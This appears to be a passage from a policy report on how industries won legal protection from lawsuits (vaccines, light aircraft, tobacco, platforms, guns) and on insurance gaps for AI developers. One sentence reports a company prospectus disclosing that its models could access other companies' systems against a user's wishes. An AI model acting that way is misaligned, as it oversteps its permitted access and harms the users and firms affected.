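| Production | $0.20 |
| Liability, at 30 to 40 percent of sales | $0.84 to $1.12 |
| Everything else, including research, expansion and profit | $1.48 to $1.76 |

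DTP clearly met the earnings condition at the old price, because liability of 84 cents to $1.12 per dose would have been six to eight times what the company charged. At $2.80, sales could apparently cover the liability with more than half of the revenue left over. Some of that went to research and new capacity, but it no longer looks as though the company had to abandon the vaccine.

Lederle could raise the price so far because all 50 states required children to be vaccinated before starting school and few companies made the vaccine. A manufacturer in that position can pass most of its legal costs on to buyers. Low earnings therefore explain why companies wanted to leave the market in the early 1980s better than they explain why the remaining one still needed help in 1986.

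A reasonable answer to this is that nobody knew whether 30 to 40 percent of sales was enough. Lederle was paying an insurance premium and setting money aside, and its insurer had agreed to cover it only until July 1985. If the reserve was too small, the rest of the business would have to cover the claims. Later events support the company's caution. After the compensation program opened, Lederle reported spending $48 million over three years on settling lawsuits, according to Pink Sheet. The four makers in the committee's survey had paid a total of $2 million in the decade to 1984.

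### Whether lawsuits drove the makers out

The country nearly ran out of DTP vaccine in December 1984. According to the Supreme Court, lawsuits caused two of the three American manufacturers to withdraw, leaving only Lederle. But the Los Angeles Times's *Vaccines*, written soon after the shortage, reported that one manufacturer had stopped production and another had technical problems, and that difficulty getting liability insurance was also a factor. The shortage ended when one of the companies that had withdrawn resumed production.

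Companies had also been leaving the vaccine business since well before the DTP suits. In the mid-1970s debate over Dull's proposals, one health official doubted that liability would drive the makers out, because their numbers had long been falling for unrelated reasons. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, reached a similar conclusion from data on companies' exits. A vaccine plant is expensive to build and hard to use for anything else, so once it exists, its owner will cut prices steeply to win a large buyer. This competition tends to leave only one or a few producers of each vaccine.

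The committee did think liability was threatening the vaccine supply, but some of its evidence came from interested parties. Manufacturers provided its figures on claims, and the Institute of Medicine disclosed that Lederle, Merck and the Mérieux Institute had helped pay for the study, along with federal agencies. Both explanations are probably partly right. High fixed costs and competition had driven companies out of the industry over many years, and the lawsuits then gave the few that remained a new reason to leave.

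Congress cared less about the reason than about how few companies remained. By 1985 Lederle was the country's only supplier of polio vaccine and supplied most of its DTP, while Merck was the only supplier of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines. If either had stopped, parents would have been legally required to obtain vaccines that no company was selling. The vaccination requirement was a much firmer public commitment than the government had made to private reactors.

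Congress considered a way to depend less on manufacturers. In 1986 Waxman's subcommittee approved a six-month stockpile of vaccines in case a manufacturer lost its insurance and stopped production, according to Pink Sheet's *House immunization authorization bill*. A stockpile would weaken a manufacturer's threat to stop production by giving the government time to find another supplier, though six months isn't long to build a vaccine plant and get its product approved.

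Vaccine makers also had a stronger regulator than nuclear operators had in 1957. Vaccines, like prescription drugs, needed federal approval before sale, and the government checked individual batches. In one earlier case, courts had held the government liable because its regulators released a batch of polio vaccine that didn't meet their own standards. The FDA's parent department promoted vaccination, which created some conflict of interest, but the FDA could refuse a license. Wyeth's experience with the Lilly vaccine suggests that a company might never get one.

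### What the 1986 Act exchanged

Waxman, who had been suspicious of the insurers ten years earlier, wrote the bill that became the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. He called it a first step toward "taking care of children hurt in the process of protecting society from epidemics", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Manufacturers, doctors and parents' groups all supported it. The parents wanted a change because lawsuits were slow and expensive, and many families with good claims got nothing.

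*National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (Mariner 1991) dates the Act to November 14, 1986, and the start of the program to October 1, 1988. The program originally covered vaccines against seven childhood diseases: diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis, polio, measles, mumps and rubella.

A family seeking no-fault compensation from the program files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. The Act's injury table lists the recognized side effects of each vaccine and how soon after the shot they should appear. If a child's illness fits the table, the family can usually avoid a long argument about what caused it. The ten-week rule for Guillain-Barré had worked similarly.

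A tax on each dose goes into a trust fund that pays the awards, so the fund's income grows with the number of people exposed to the risk. This suits a product that injures a few people every year. It would suit a reactor accident badly, because the fund might have to pay out decades of contributions at once. Congress could also write the law without deciding how bad the worst case would be, which may be why the lack of a worst-case figure didn't matter in 1986, although a law that caps the total for one disaster seems to need one.

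In return for the tax, manufacturers got relief from most lawsuits. Families must go through the program first, but they can still go to court if they reject the result. Prices seem to have fallen a lot as a result. Pink Sheet reported that Connaught, another DTP maker, told a meeting it had cut its price by 59 percent since 1987, mainly because it expected less litigation. Thirty plaintiffs had dropped their suits against the company and gone to the federal program instead, but another 50 people with DTP claims had chosen to continue in court.

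For more than twenty years, it was unclear how much the Act protected manufacturers. If a vaccine carried proper warnings, the Act protects its manufacturer from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared." This could be read as letting a jury decide whether a different design would have avoided the injury. The Idaho verdict against Lederle rested on that theory, so on this reading manufacturers would still have faced one of the claims they feared most.

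In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC*, holding that the Act preempts every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Families can still sue if the manufacturer made a batch badly or failed to give proper warnings. The Court reasoned partly from the terms of the bargain, in which manufacturers fund the compensation program in exchange for avoiding lawsuits. It said that taxing their products while leaving them open to design claims would have given them little reason to return to the market.

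The ruling leaves federal agencies with most of the responsibility for making vaccines safer. The Act requires research into vaccine safety and requires manufacturers and health workers to report adverse reactions, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Federal Preemption in Childhood Vaccine Liability Case*. If a company knows of a safer design and doesn't adopt it, the family of an injured child can claim from the fund but can't make the company pay damages for that choice.

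The program has since grown to include flu vaccine, the product that first brought the makers to Congress. It was still handling claims in June 2026, according to HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026). (HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, is part of the federal health department.)

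## Light aircraft, tobacco, guns and internet platforms: which conditions are necessary

The nuclear and vaccine industries both won protection, so the five conditions also need testing on industries that lacked some of them. Between 1986 and 2005, Congress considered limiting lawsuits against small-aircraft makers, cigarette companies, internet platforms and gun makers, and it passed limits for all of them except the cigarette companies.

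### Light aircraft: Cessna stopped and Congress waited

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1979 and about 2,500 in 1985, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). In 1986 Cessna, the largest of them, stopped making planes with piston engines, the kind most private pilots fly. Cessna's chairman, Russell Meyer, told senators that year that "left unchecked, product liability costs will destroy this industry," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Industry Calls for Changes in Liability Laws*.

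A small plane can fly for 40 years or more, and its maker could face a lawsuit over a crash at any point in that time. Most claims involved planes built long ago, but the company had to recover the cost from the few new ones it sold. The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1977 to $210 million in 1985, according to AirTAP's *Persistence and Perseverance Pays* (1994). Spread over 2,500 planes, $210 million comes to $84,000 each. That is within the manufacturers' own estimate of $70,000 to $100,000, reported in FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*.

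If the industry had still been selling 18,000 planes a year, the same costs would have been less than $12,000 per plane. The fall in sales therefore raised the cost per plane about as much as the growth in claims did. Lawsuits probably caused only part of that fall, since there was also a recession and very high interest rates in the early 1980s.

Manufacturers wanted a federal standard to replace the varying state rules. Their supporters included Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, and Senator Nancy Kassebaum, who sponsored a bill. Both represented Kansas, where Cessna is based. Even so, Congress didn't pass the General Aviation Revitalization Act until 1994, three years after Piper, another large manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy.

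The Act bars most suits against a manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after a plane's first delivery. Each new part has its own 18-year period, which starts when it is installed. As AVweb's *GARA* explains, the limit doesn't protect a manufacturer that knowingly hid information from the Federal Aviation Administration, and people hurt on the ground can still sue. The Act overrides conflicting state laws.

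The manufacturers gave little in return. They didn't pay into a compensation fund or accept a new regulator, though the aviation agency already had to approve their designs. Their main offer was Cessna's promise to start building piston planes again.

Cessna would have gained from the law even if it had broken that promise. The pilots' association AOPA published estimates by the firm First Equity that Cessna was spending $20 million a year on product liability and held $180 million to $200 million in reserve for claims. First Equity also calculated that the number of planes young enough to expose their makers to suits would fall from nearly 95,000 to 26,000 in six years. It speculated that the savings would more than cover any losses on new light planes.

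Cessna resumed production but was slow to reach the output it had promised, according to the journalist Graham Warwick. The industry's total deliveries rose from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000. The 2000 total was still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, which is another reason to doubt that liability was the whole problem.

This case supports the idea that exit matters, because Cessna left the market and came back after the law changed. It also shows that an industry can get protection when the public need for its product is modest. President Bill Clinton's signing statement, in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), emphasized jobs and exports. No law required people to own light aircraft, and the government had little reason to hurry. Congress acted eight years after Cessna's exit, whereas it passed the childhood vaccine law within two years of the DTP shortage.

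### Tobacco: what a rich industry offered

In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general began suing the cigarette companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, had spent treating smokers. About 40 states had sued by June 20, 1997, when a group of attorneys general and the major companies announced a settlement, parts of which needed an act of Congress.

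*Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (National Center for Public Policy Research, 1997) committed the companies to paying $368.5 billion over 25 years, with $10 billion at the start and then yearly amounts that rose from $8.5 billion to $15 billion. They would also accept FDA regulation, including limits on nicotine, and publish their internal health research. They would stop advertising outdoors and using cartoon characters such as Joe Camel. They would owe more if teenage smoking didn't fall fast enough.

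In exchange, Congress would end the state lawsuits and class actions. Smokers could still sue individually, but they couldn't win punitive damages for the companies' past conduct. The settlement also set an unusual liability cap. In any one year, the industry would pay no more than a third of its base payment in judgments and settlements, and it would pay anything above that in a later year.

The companies could also subtract 80 cents from their yearly payment for every dollar they paid to people who sued them. Once the yearly payment reached $15 billion, the cap on judgments would be about $5 billion. Paying that much would reduce the yearly payment by $4 billion, so the worst year in court would cost the industry only about $1 billion extra, plus legal fees.

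Under the negotiators' plan, companies that refused to join would get no protection from lawsuits. They would also have to put 150 percent of their share of most of the yearly payment into a reserve and keep it there for 35 years to pay claims. Staying out to undercut the companies that joined would therefore have been expensive.

The tobacco companies could afford such a large offer. The House Judiciary Committee's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005), a report on the later gun bill, put cigarette sales at an average of $45 billion a year. Under the tobacco proposal, companies were also expected to raise prices to cover the payments, so smokers would have paid much of the cost. One speaker at a U.S. House hearing pointed out that tobacco stocks had risen as soon as the companies announced the deal. Investors seem to have thought the protection was worth more than the payments.

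The cigarette companies couldn't plausibly threaten to stop selling cigarettes. Doing so would have cost them far more than the lawsuits had, and many health officials would have welcomed it. The same House speaker said that without limits on liability, the industry would instead refuse to fund antismoking programs, submit to regulation or change its behavior to reduce teenage smoking.

Some of that cooperation was valuable. The Constitution partly protects advertising, so courts might have struck down some of the advertising restrictions if Congress had imposed them. Under the settlement, the companies would have signed court orders waiving that objection. Their consent to FDA regulation was less valuable, because Congress could grant the agency that authority at any time. The companies were disputing whether the FDA already had it under existing law, and the Supreme Court agreed with them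 in 2000 that it did not.

### Why the 1998 bill failed

Congress liked what the industry offered better than what it would have to give in return. By January 1998 it had backed away from many of the specific terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Tobacco Settlement Isn't Setting Congress on Fire* (1998). The limits on lawsuits had critics on the right as well as the left. A witness from the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Response to Supplementary Questions on the Global Tobacco Settlement* that the combined restrictions violated people's right to due process.

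A May 1998 summary in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council compares two versions of the Senate bill. One capped the companies' liability at $8 billion a year, while the other, an amendment by Senators Judd Gregg and Patrick Leahy, offered them no special relief.

The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco, Opioids, and Global Settlements* (2019) reports that the bill would have raised the industry's payments to $516 billion and strengthened the FDA's powers. But it would have settled only the pending government suits and one class action, leaving everyone else free to sue. The companies would have paid 40 percent more for much less protection. They withdrew their support, and the bill failed that summer.

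Later in 1998, four of the largest companies settled directly with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had separate settlements worth $40 billion. Together, the settlements came to about two-thirds of the original offer. The companies still accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on billboard and public transport advertisements, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2019).

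The settlement left out everything that only Congress could provide. The companies didn't have to accept FDA regulation, and they got no protection from lawsuits by people outside the agreement. Smokers could still bring class actions and seek punitive damages, with no yearly cap on damages. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco without limiting the companies' liability in return.

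The companies could offer money and cooperation, and the states accepted some of both. Congress had less reason to make a deal, because it could regulate the industry without the companies' consent and wouldn't lose a product it needed if the talks failed. A wealthy industry in this position can get legislators to negotiate, but it has trouble stopping them from keeping its concessions and removing the liability protection it wanted in return.

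### Internet platforms: a theory about speech

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. An earlier ruling had cleared its rival CompuServe, which hadn't reviewed the material at issue. A company that tried to remove offensive posts could therefore face more legal risk than one that ignored them.

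Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post and protects them when they remove material in good faith. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, call Section 230 a "deregulatory exemption" from normal liability.

The reasons Congress gave in Section 230 are that the internet should keep growing with little regulation and that companies should be free to filter what appears on it. The statute doesn't mention insolvency or companies leaving the business. Platforms may have raised those fears while lobbying, but the case for Section 230 didn't depend on them and would apply equally to a platform with enormous profits.

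The platforms accepted few duties in return, and they ended up with fewer than Congress intended. The same Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down that part in 1997 and left the protection from lawsuits in place.

Schonander and MacCarthy write that Section 230 is generally understood not to cover generative AI, because the developer's model helps produce the content. They also describe recent rulings that let people sue social media companies over addictive design rather than users' posts. An industry that is protected because it only carries other people's speech may lose that protection when it does something else.

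### Gun makers: insolvency claims and other people's crimes

Starting in the late 1990s, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers to recover the public costs of shootings, such as policing and emergency medical care. Unlike the platforms, the gun makers said that lawsuits could ruin them. The House Judiciary Committee's report put the industry's sales at $1.5 billion a year and described its profit margins as very narrow. It quoted John Coale, a lawyer suing the companies, as saying that legal fees alone could bankrupt the industry.

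Several small companies did fail. Davis Industries, a maker of cheap handguns, filed for bankruptcy in May 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that Davis and Lorcin Engineering had cited litigation costs and that Sundance Industries couldn't pay its legal fees. The Los Angeles Times' *Colt Said to Be Cutting Handgun Sales* cited unnamed sources in Newsweek as saying that Colt, a much better-known company, was largely giving up consumer handguns.

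Everytown Law's *Special Topic*, part of a guide for lawyers who sue gun companies, disputes the insolvency claim. It says that when the law passed in 2005, there was no evidence that any gun company had filed for bankruptcy because of the lawsuits then pending. That statement may be consistent with the earlier failures, which happened about six years before the vote. Insolvency seems to have been a real danger for some small makers, but the evidence that it threatened the whole industry in 2005 is weaker.

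Supporters also claimed that the country needed these companies. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, warned that lawsuits might force the military to buy its sidearms from foreign manufacturers. The Violence Policy Center's *Senate Majority Leader Frist Says American Gun Companies at Risk* pointed out that his example, Beretta, was an Italian company that already supplied the standard military pistol.

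The main argument for the bill, stated in the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2005), was that the maker of a legal product without defects shouldn't have to pay for someone else's crime. The House committee traced the steps between a gun's manufacture and a city's costs: the manufacturer sells to a licensed distributor, the distributor sells to a licensed dealer, the gun reaches the illegal market, a criminal uses it, and the city pays for the response. This argument applies equally to rich and struggling gun makers, and it doesn't require them to be indispensable.

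The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns and required courts to dismiss those already under way. People can still sue if a gun is defective, if the company knowingly broke a law on gun sales and this led to the harm, or if a dealer supplied a gun to someone likely to misuse it.

The bill's opponents gave a simpler explanation for its success. In the Congressional Record's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005), Senator Edward Kennedy said its purpose was to repay the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, not to prevent bankruptcies. He recalled that a year earlier the Senate had attached a renewal of the assault weapons ban to a similar bill. The NRA then told its supporters to vote against the bill it had been lobbying for, and the bill failed.

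If Kennedy's account is right, the NRA could have had protection in exchange for regulation but chose to wait. In 2005 the Senate passed a new bill without the ban, 65 to 31, with 14 Democrats in favor, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Smith & Wesson's shares rose 25 percent that day.

The new duties were small. Licensed dealers had to supply a lock or other safety device with each handgun, according to NRA-ILA's *Today's Update On S. 397* (2005), and senators added tougher penalties for criminals who use armor-piercing ammunition. Existing oversight was also weak. Kennedy said that guns were exempt from consumer safety standards and that the law limited federal inspections of dealers to one a year. He added that inspecting every dealer's records once would take 22 years at the agency's current funding.

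### Necessary for what?

The table shows the results of the tests for the two original bargains and the four new cases. Some of these judgments are debatable, especially those about insurance, which played a smaller part in the later debates.

| Case | Insurers fell short | Accepted worst-case figure | Claims large relative to earnings | State committed to the product | Strong regulator | Result |
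|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Only if the risk of ruin counts | Yes | Partly | Liability cap and indemnity |
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Partly | No | Yes, before prices rose | Yes | Yes | No-fault fund and fewer lawsuits |
| Light aircraft, 1994 | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes | 18-year limit on suits |
| Internet platforms, 1996 | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | Broad protection |
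| Tobacco, 1997–98 | Unclear | No | No | No | Not yet | No federal protection |
| Guns, 2005 | Unclear | No | For some small makers | No | No | Broad protection |

A condition is unnecessary for legal protection if any industry has gotten protection without it. Four industries got protection without an accepted worst-case figure, three without a firm public commitment to their product, and two without a strong regulator. At least three of the five conditions are therefore unnecessary for protection in general.

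A liability bargain, in which an industry accepts substantial duties in return for legal protection, might still require both a state committed to the product and companies that could credibly stop making it. The nuclear and vaccine industries accepted such duties, and both conditions were present in each case. Aircraft makers, platforms and gun makers gave up so little that their laws hardly count as bargains. None of the other cases contradicts the idea that a bargain needs both conditions, but two successes are weak evidence for it, particularly since the conditions were drawn from those same two cases.

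Tobacco is the only failure in the table. It lacked several conditions and also had problems that aren't on the list. Its products killed customers who used them as intended, and the states accused the companies of hiding what they knew. Any of these could explain why Congress refused, and one case can't show which mattered. The failure wasn't obvious in advance, since many of the officials suing the industry initially supported the proposal.

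It is even harder to say whether the conditions are sufficient, because no industry in the table clearly meets all five. The aircraft case and Congress's delay over the swine flu vaccine both suggest that a real exit isn't enough to get a quick response. Some industries may also have met most of the conditions, asked for help and received none. Such cases attract less attention than laws that passed, so any list of famous examples will probably make the conditions look more powerful than they are.

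Political influence remains a serious rival explanation. It fits the gun law well, and Cessna's allies in Kansas must have helped. But the cigarette companies had plenty of money and lobbyists and still lost. Perhaps this is because the NRA could threaten senators with gun owners' votes, while few smokers were likely to vote on whether their cigarette company could be sued.

An industry that can't credibly threaten to leave the market might therefore still win protection through organized voters or a persuasive theory that someone else is to blame. Such a theory protects an industry only from liability for what other people do. The gun law doesn't cover a pistol that explodes in its owner's hand, and Section 230 doesn't cover what a platform writes itself. OpenAI is already arguing, in the Florida State University case, that it isn't responsible for another person's crime. That argument would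 be little help to a developer whose AI system caused harm without anyone misusing it.

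## Insurance cover and worst-case losses at AI developers

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October 2026, it told investors in its prospectus that its models could gain access to other companies' systems against a user's wishes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It added that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the loss from a catastrophic AI incident.

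Anthropic's statement bears directly on the first two conditions. If it is right, insurers offer far less cover than a developer could need. A prospectus is weak evidence by itself, though, because companies list risks partly so that investors can't later say they weren't warned, and an expert on share offerings told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. It would help to know whether anyone has estimated how much a developer could owe.

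Discussions of AI insurance often confuse businesses that use AI with the companies that develop it. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers and the company that trained the underlying model both need cover for the chatbot's mistakes, but they buy different policies and face different claims. Most of the insurance exclusions reported in 2026 concern businesses like the bank, whereas the first condition is about developers.

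### What developers can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the insurance broker Aon. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares this with the several billion dollars of cover that one large company can buy for well-understood risks such as property damage. The $300 million is also less than half of what insurance pools offered for a single nuclear reactor in 1957, almost $700 million in today's money.

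Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and its insurance didn't cover the whole amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic was using its own money and that OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for claims. The settlement shows that even without a disaster, a lawsuit can cost five times a leading developer's reported cover, though it is little guide to what a developer would owe after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

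Setting money aside for claims is sometimes called self-insurance, and a company can do it through a captive, a subsidiary that exists to insure its parent. A captive may have tax advantages and can pass some of the risk to outside insurers. The developer still pays any claims those insurers don't cover.

By October 2026, insurance executives were reporting a shortage of cover for AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage arm of Marsh, said there was too little capacity for every risk created by the AI boom, but that this was changing. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers errors by AI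 models up to a limit of $50 million.

Testudo sells AI insurance and brokers earn money by arranging it, so both benefit if developers worry about being underinsured. Anthropic isn't neutral either, because a company that might want help from Congress has some reason to say that insurers can't provide it. But the reported policy sizes also suggest that cover is limited, and insurers would presumably rather sell larger policies if they could.

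Demand for catastrophe cover may also be lower than Lewin-Smith suggests. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and that a specialized insurer for AI developers is unlikely to appear unless the government requires developers to buy cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the article. One reason to believe him is that a company gains little from insuring losses above its own assets. It couldn't pay those losses itself, so the cover would mostly protect other people.

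A developer might still buy a $50 million policy to reassure regulators and investors, which is how insurers market these policies, according to Hindustan Times. The policy means that an outside company has tested the model and put some of its own money at risk, which has some value even if the sum is tiny compared with the possible loss.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger capacity figure, stating that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private insurance market without exceeding its capacity. AIUC led the work, and the many co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Aon and the insurer QBE, though being listed doesn't mean that they endorse every claim.

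Their $20 billion figure is compatible with OpenAI's $300 million because it covers what insurers around the world might manage to pay after an AI disaster if the claims came in on thousands of separate policies held by hospitals, banks and factories. A group of insurers wouldn't necessarily promise that much to one developer. The co-authors think AI policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on things like incident data and safety standards.

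CSIS compares AI developers' situation with that of nuclear power, and the comparison works better once an error in its history is corrected. Private insurers in the 1950s offered a record amount of cover for reactors, although CSIS says they wouldn't cover them at any price that utilities could pay. AI developers, like reactor owners then, can get some insurance but not enough.

### Businesses that use AI

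Many American insurers use standard policy forms from the Insurance Services Office, part of Verisk. In January 2026, the office introduced forms that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property.

Verisk's three forms vary in scope, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a shop would not be covered if its chatbot libeled a competitor but would still be covered if a customer was physically hurt. The third excludes injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

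Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to policies covering directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims based on or attributable to the use of AI, which it defines as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, warns in *“A-Eye” on Coverage* that insurers may use such language to reject ordinary claims in which AI played only a small part.

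Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The total is high partly because insurers must file separately in each state, and it averages about 48 per state. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of large insurers' requests.

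However, approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, but it has said that it doesn't currently plan to use this one. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were using them. He also argued that exclusions help keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't remove a risk from a policy may refuse to sell it.

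Insurers that use AI exclusions could lose customers. In October Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed such terms. This is a serious threat because Marsh is the world's largest insurance broker, although it would be less effective if every insurer excluded AI.

For now, most businesses probably still have some cover. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. For example, Jones Day says that general liability insurance may cover an accident caused by a self-driving vehicle, and that employment insurance may pay if an AI hiring tool discriminates against applicants. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, surveyed 600 business insurance customers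 in early 2025 and found that over 60 percent of medium-sized and large firms believed they were already insured for generative AI. Some of these firms may find that they are not covered when they make a claim.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some risks, older policies may cover others without mentioning them, and insurers are starting to exclude others.

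CSIS gives a bleaker picture, based on a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance. It counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and treats this as evidence that insurers are retreating. But the Geneva Association adapted that table from a 2023 Aon analysis, which predates the new exclusions. Many of the excluded combinations are also unsurprising. For example, insurance against employees' discrimination claims doesn't cover patent infringement, with or without AI, and a company that wants patent cover can buy a different policy.

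A business that loses its silent cover can turn to a specialist insurer. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That could be plenty for an accounting firm whose software makes an expensive mistake, but the terms are often narrow. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only one named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude systems whose behavior the customer can't explain. The second restriction could rule out most chatbots.

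These exclusions affect developers mainly through their customers. A hospital without insurance may delay buying an AI system, or ask the developer to promise to pay if something goes wrong. Lost sales would hurt the developer but wouldn't make it liable for anything new. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence for the first condition, although they are the evidence people usually cite.

### Why AI is hard to insure

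Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The first five concern whether an insurer can calculate a price, the next two whether the policy would suit buyers and sellers, and the last two whether society and the law would accept it. The table summarizes the criteria and the Geneva Association's concerns about generative AI.

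| Criterion | What insurers need | Concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, with some pattern | Failures are hard to predict without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers could survive | One fault could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Typical claims of moderate size | Fines and reputational damage could be very large |
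| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to learn from | Few past claims, though there should be more in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who don't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how customers use AI |
| Premiums | Prices that cover claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
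| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Some uses of AI produce harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Clear and lawful terms | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Generative AI fails three of these tests outright. The Geneva Association's summary lists them as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The ratings in its full report are consistent with that list, since all the worst ones are among the first five criteria. CSIS gives the same three in its detailed discussion, but its main findings replace average loss with loss frequency. That looks like a mistake, since the Geneva Association expects there to be enough claims in the medium term.

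The exact count probably doesn't deserve much weight. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and says people could reasonably disagree about them. It also assessed the risks to businesses that use generative AI, rather than the risk that a developer would be liable for a catastrophe.

Information asymmetry is a familiar problem in insurance. A company that knows its AI system is unreliable has more reason to buy cover than one with a safe system, and once it has cover it has less reason to fix the problem. In other fields, insurers deal with this by inspecting the customer. For AI, they might test the model or require an audit, but the methods are still new.

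The evidence about average losses is less convincing because it combines very different kinds of loss. CSIS lists an Air Canada chatbot's error that cost 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup that used fake video of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Google may never have to pay the defamation claim, and the Arup loss was a theft by criminals. The amounts vary enormously, but an insurer wouldn't price a chatbot's refund error and a copyright settlement as one kind of risk.

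### When every customer has the same accident

The most important criterion for developers is the maximum possible loss, because many businesses depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues write that three companies supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments. According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

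A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to price. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing the full amount in a given year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. In almost every year, there will be between 70 and 130 claims. The insurer can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and keep about $30 million in reserve for a bad year.

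Suppose instead that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and that their losses come from a fault in it. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that the fault appears and every business loses $1 million. Each customer's risk is the same as before, and the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

The insurer needs access to that $10 billion every year to be able to pay every claim. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting their money at risk, the insurer must pay them an extra $500 million annually, five times the expected claims. Each customer would then pay about $60,000 for protection worth $10,000 on average, and many would go without.

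The insurer also can't learn the true probability of disaster from experience. After ten years without a disaster, it still couldn't tell whether the yearly chance was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. That record would also be about old models, because developers replace them often. Trout and colleagues therefore expect past claims to be a poor guide, and suggest insurers rely more on testing current systems.

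They also recommend that, at least for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. This would protect the insurers but leave their customers bearing the most dangerous part of the risk.

Those customers might not be able to recover the cost from the developer, either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers have comparable terms. A company that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $20 million because of it could recover at most 1 percent of its loss under such a contract. These contracts already give developers a kind of liability cap toward their business customers without legislation.

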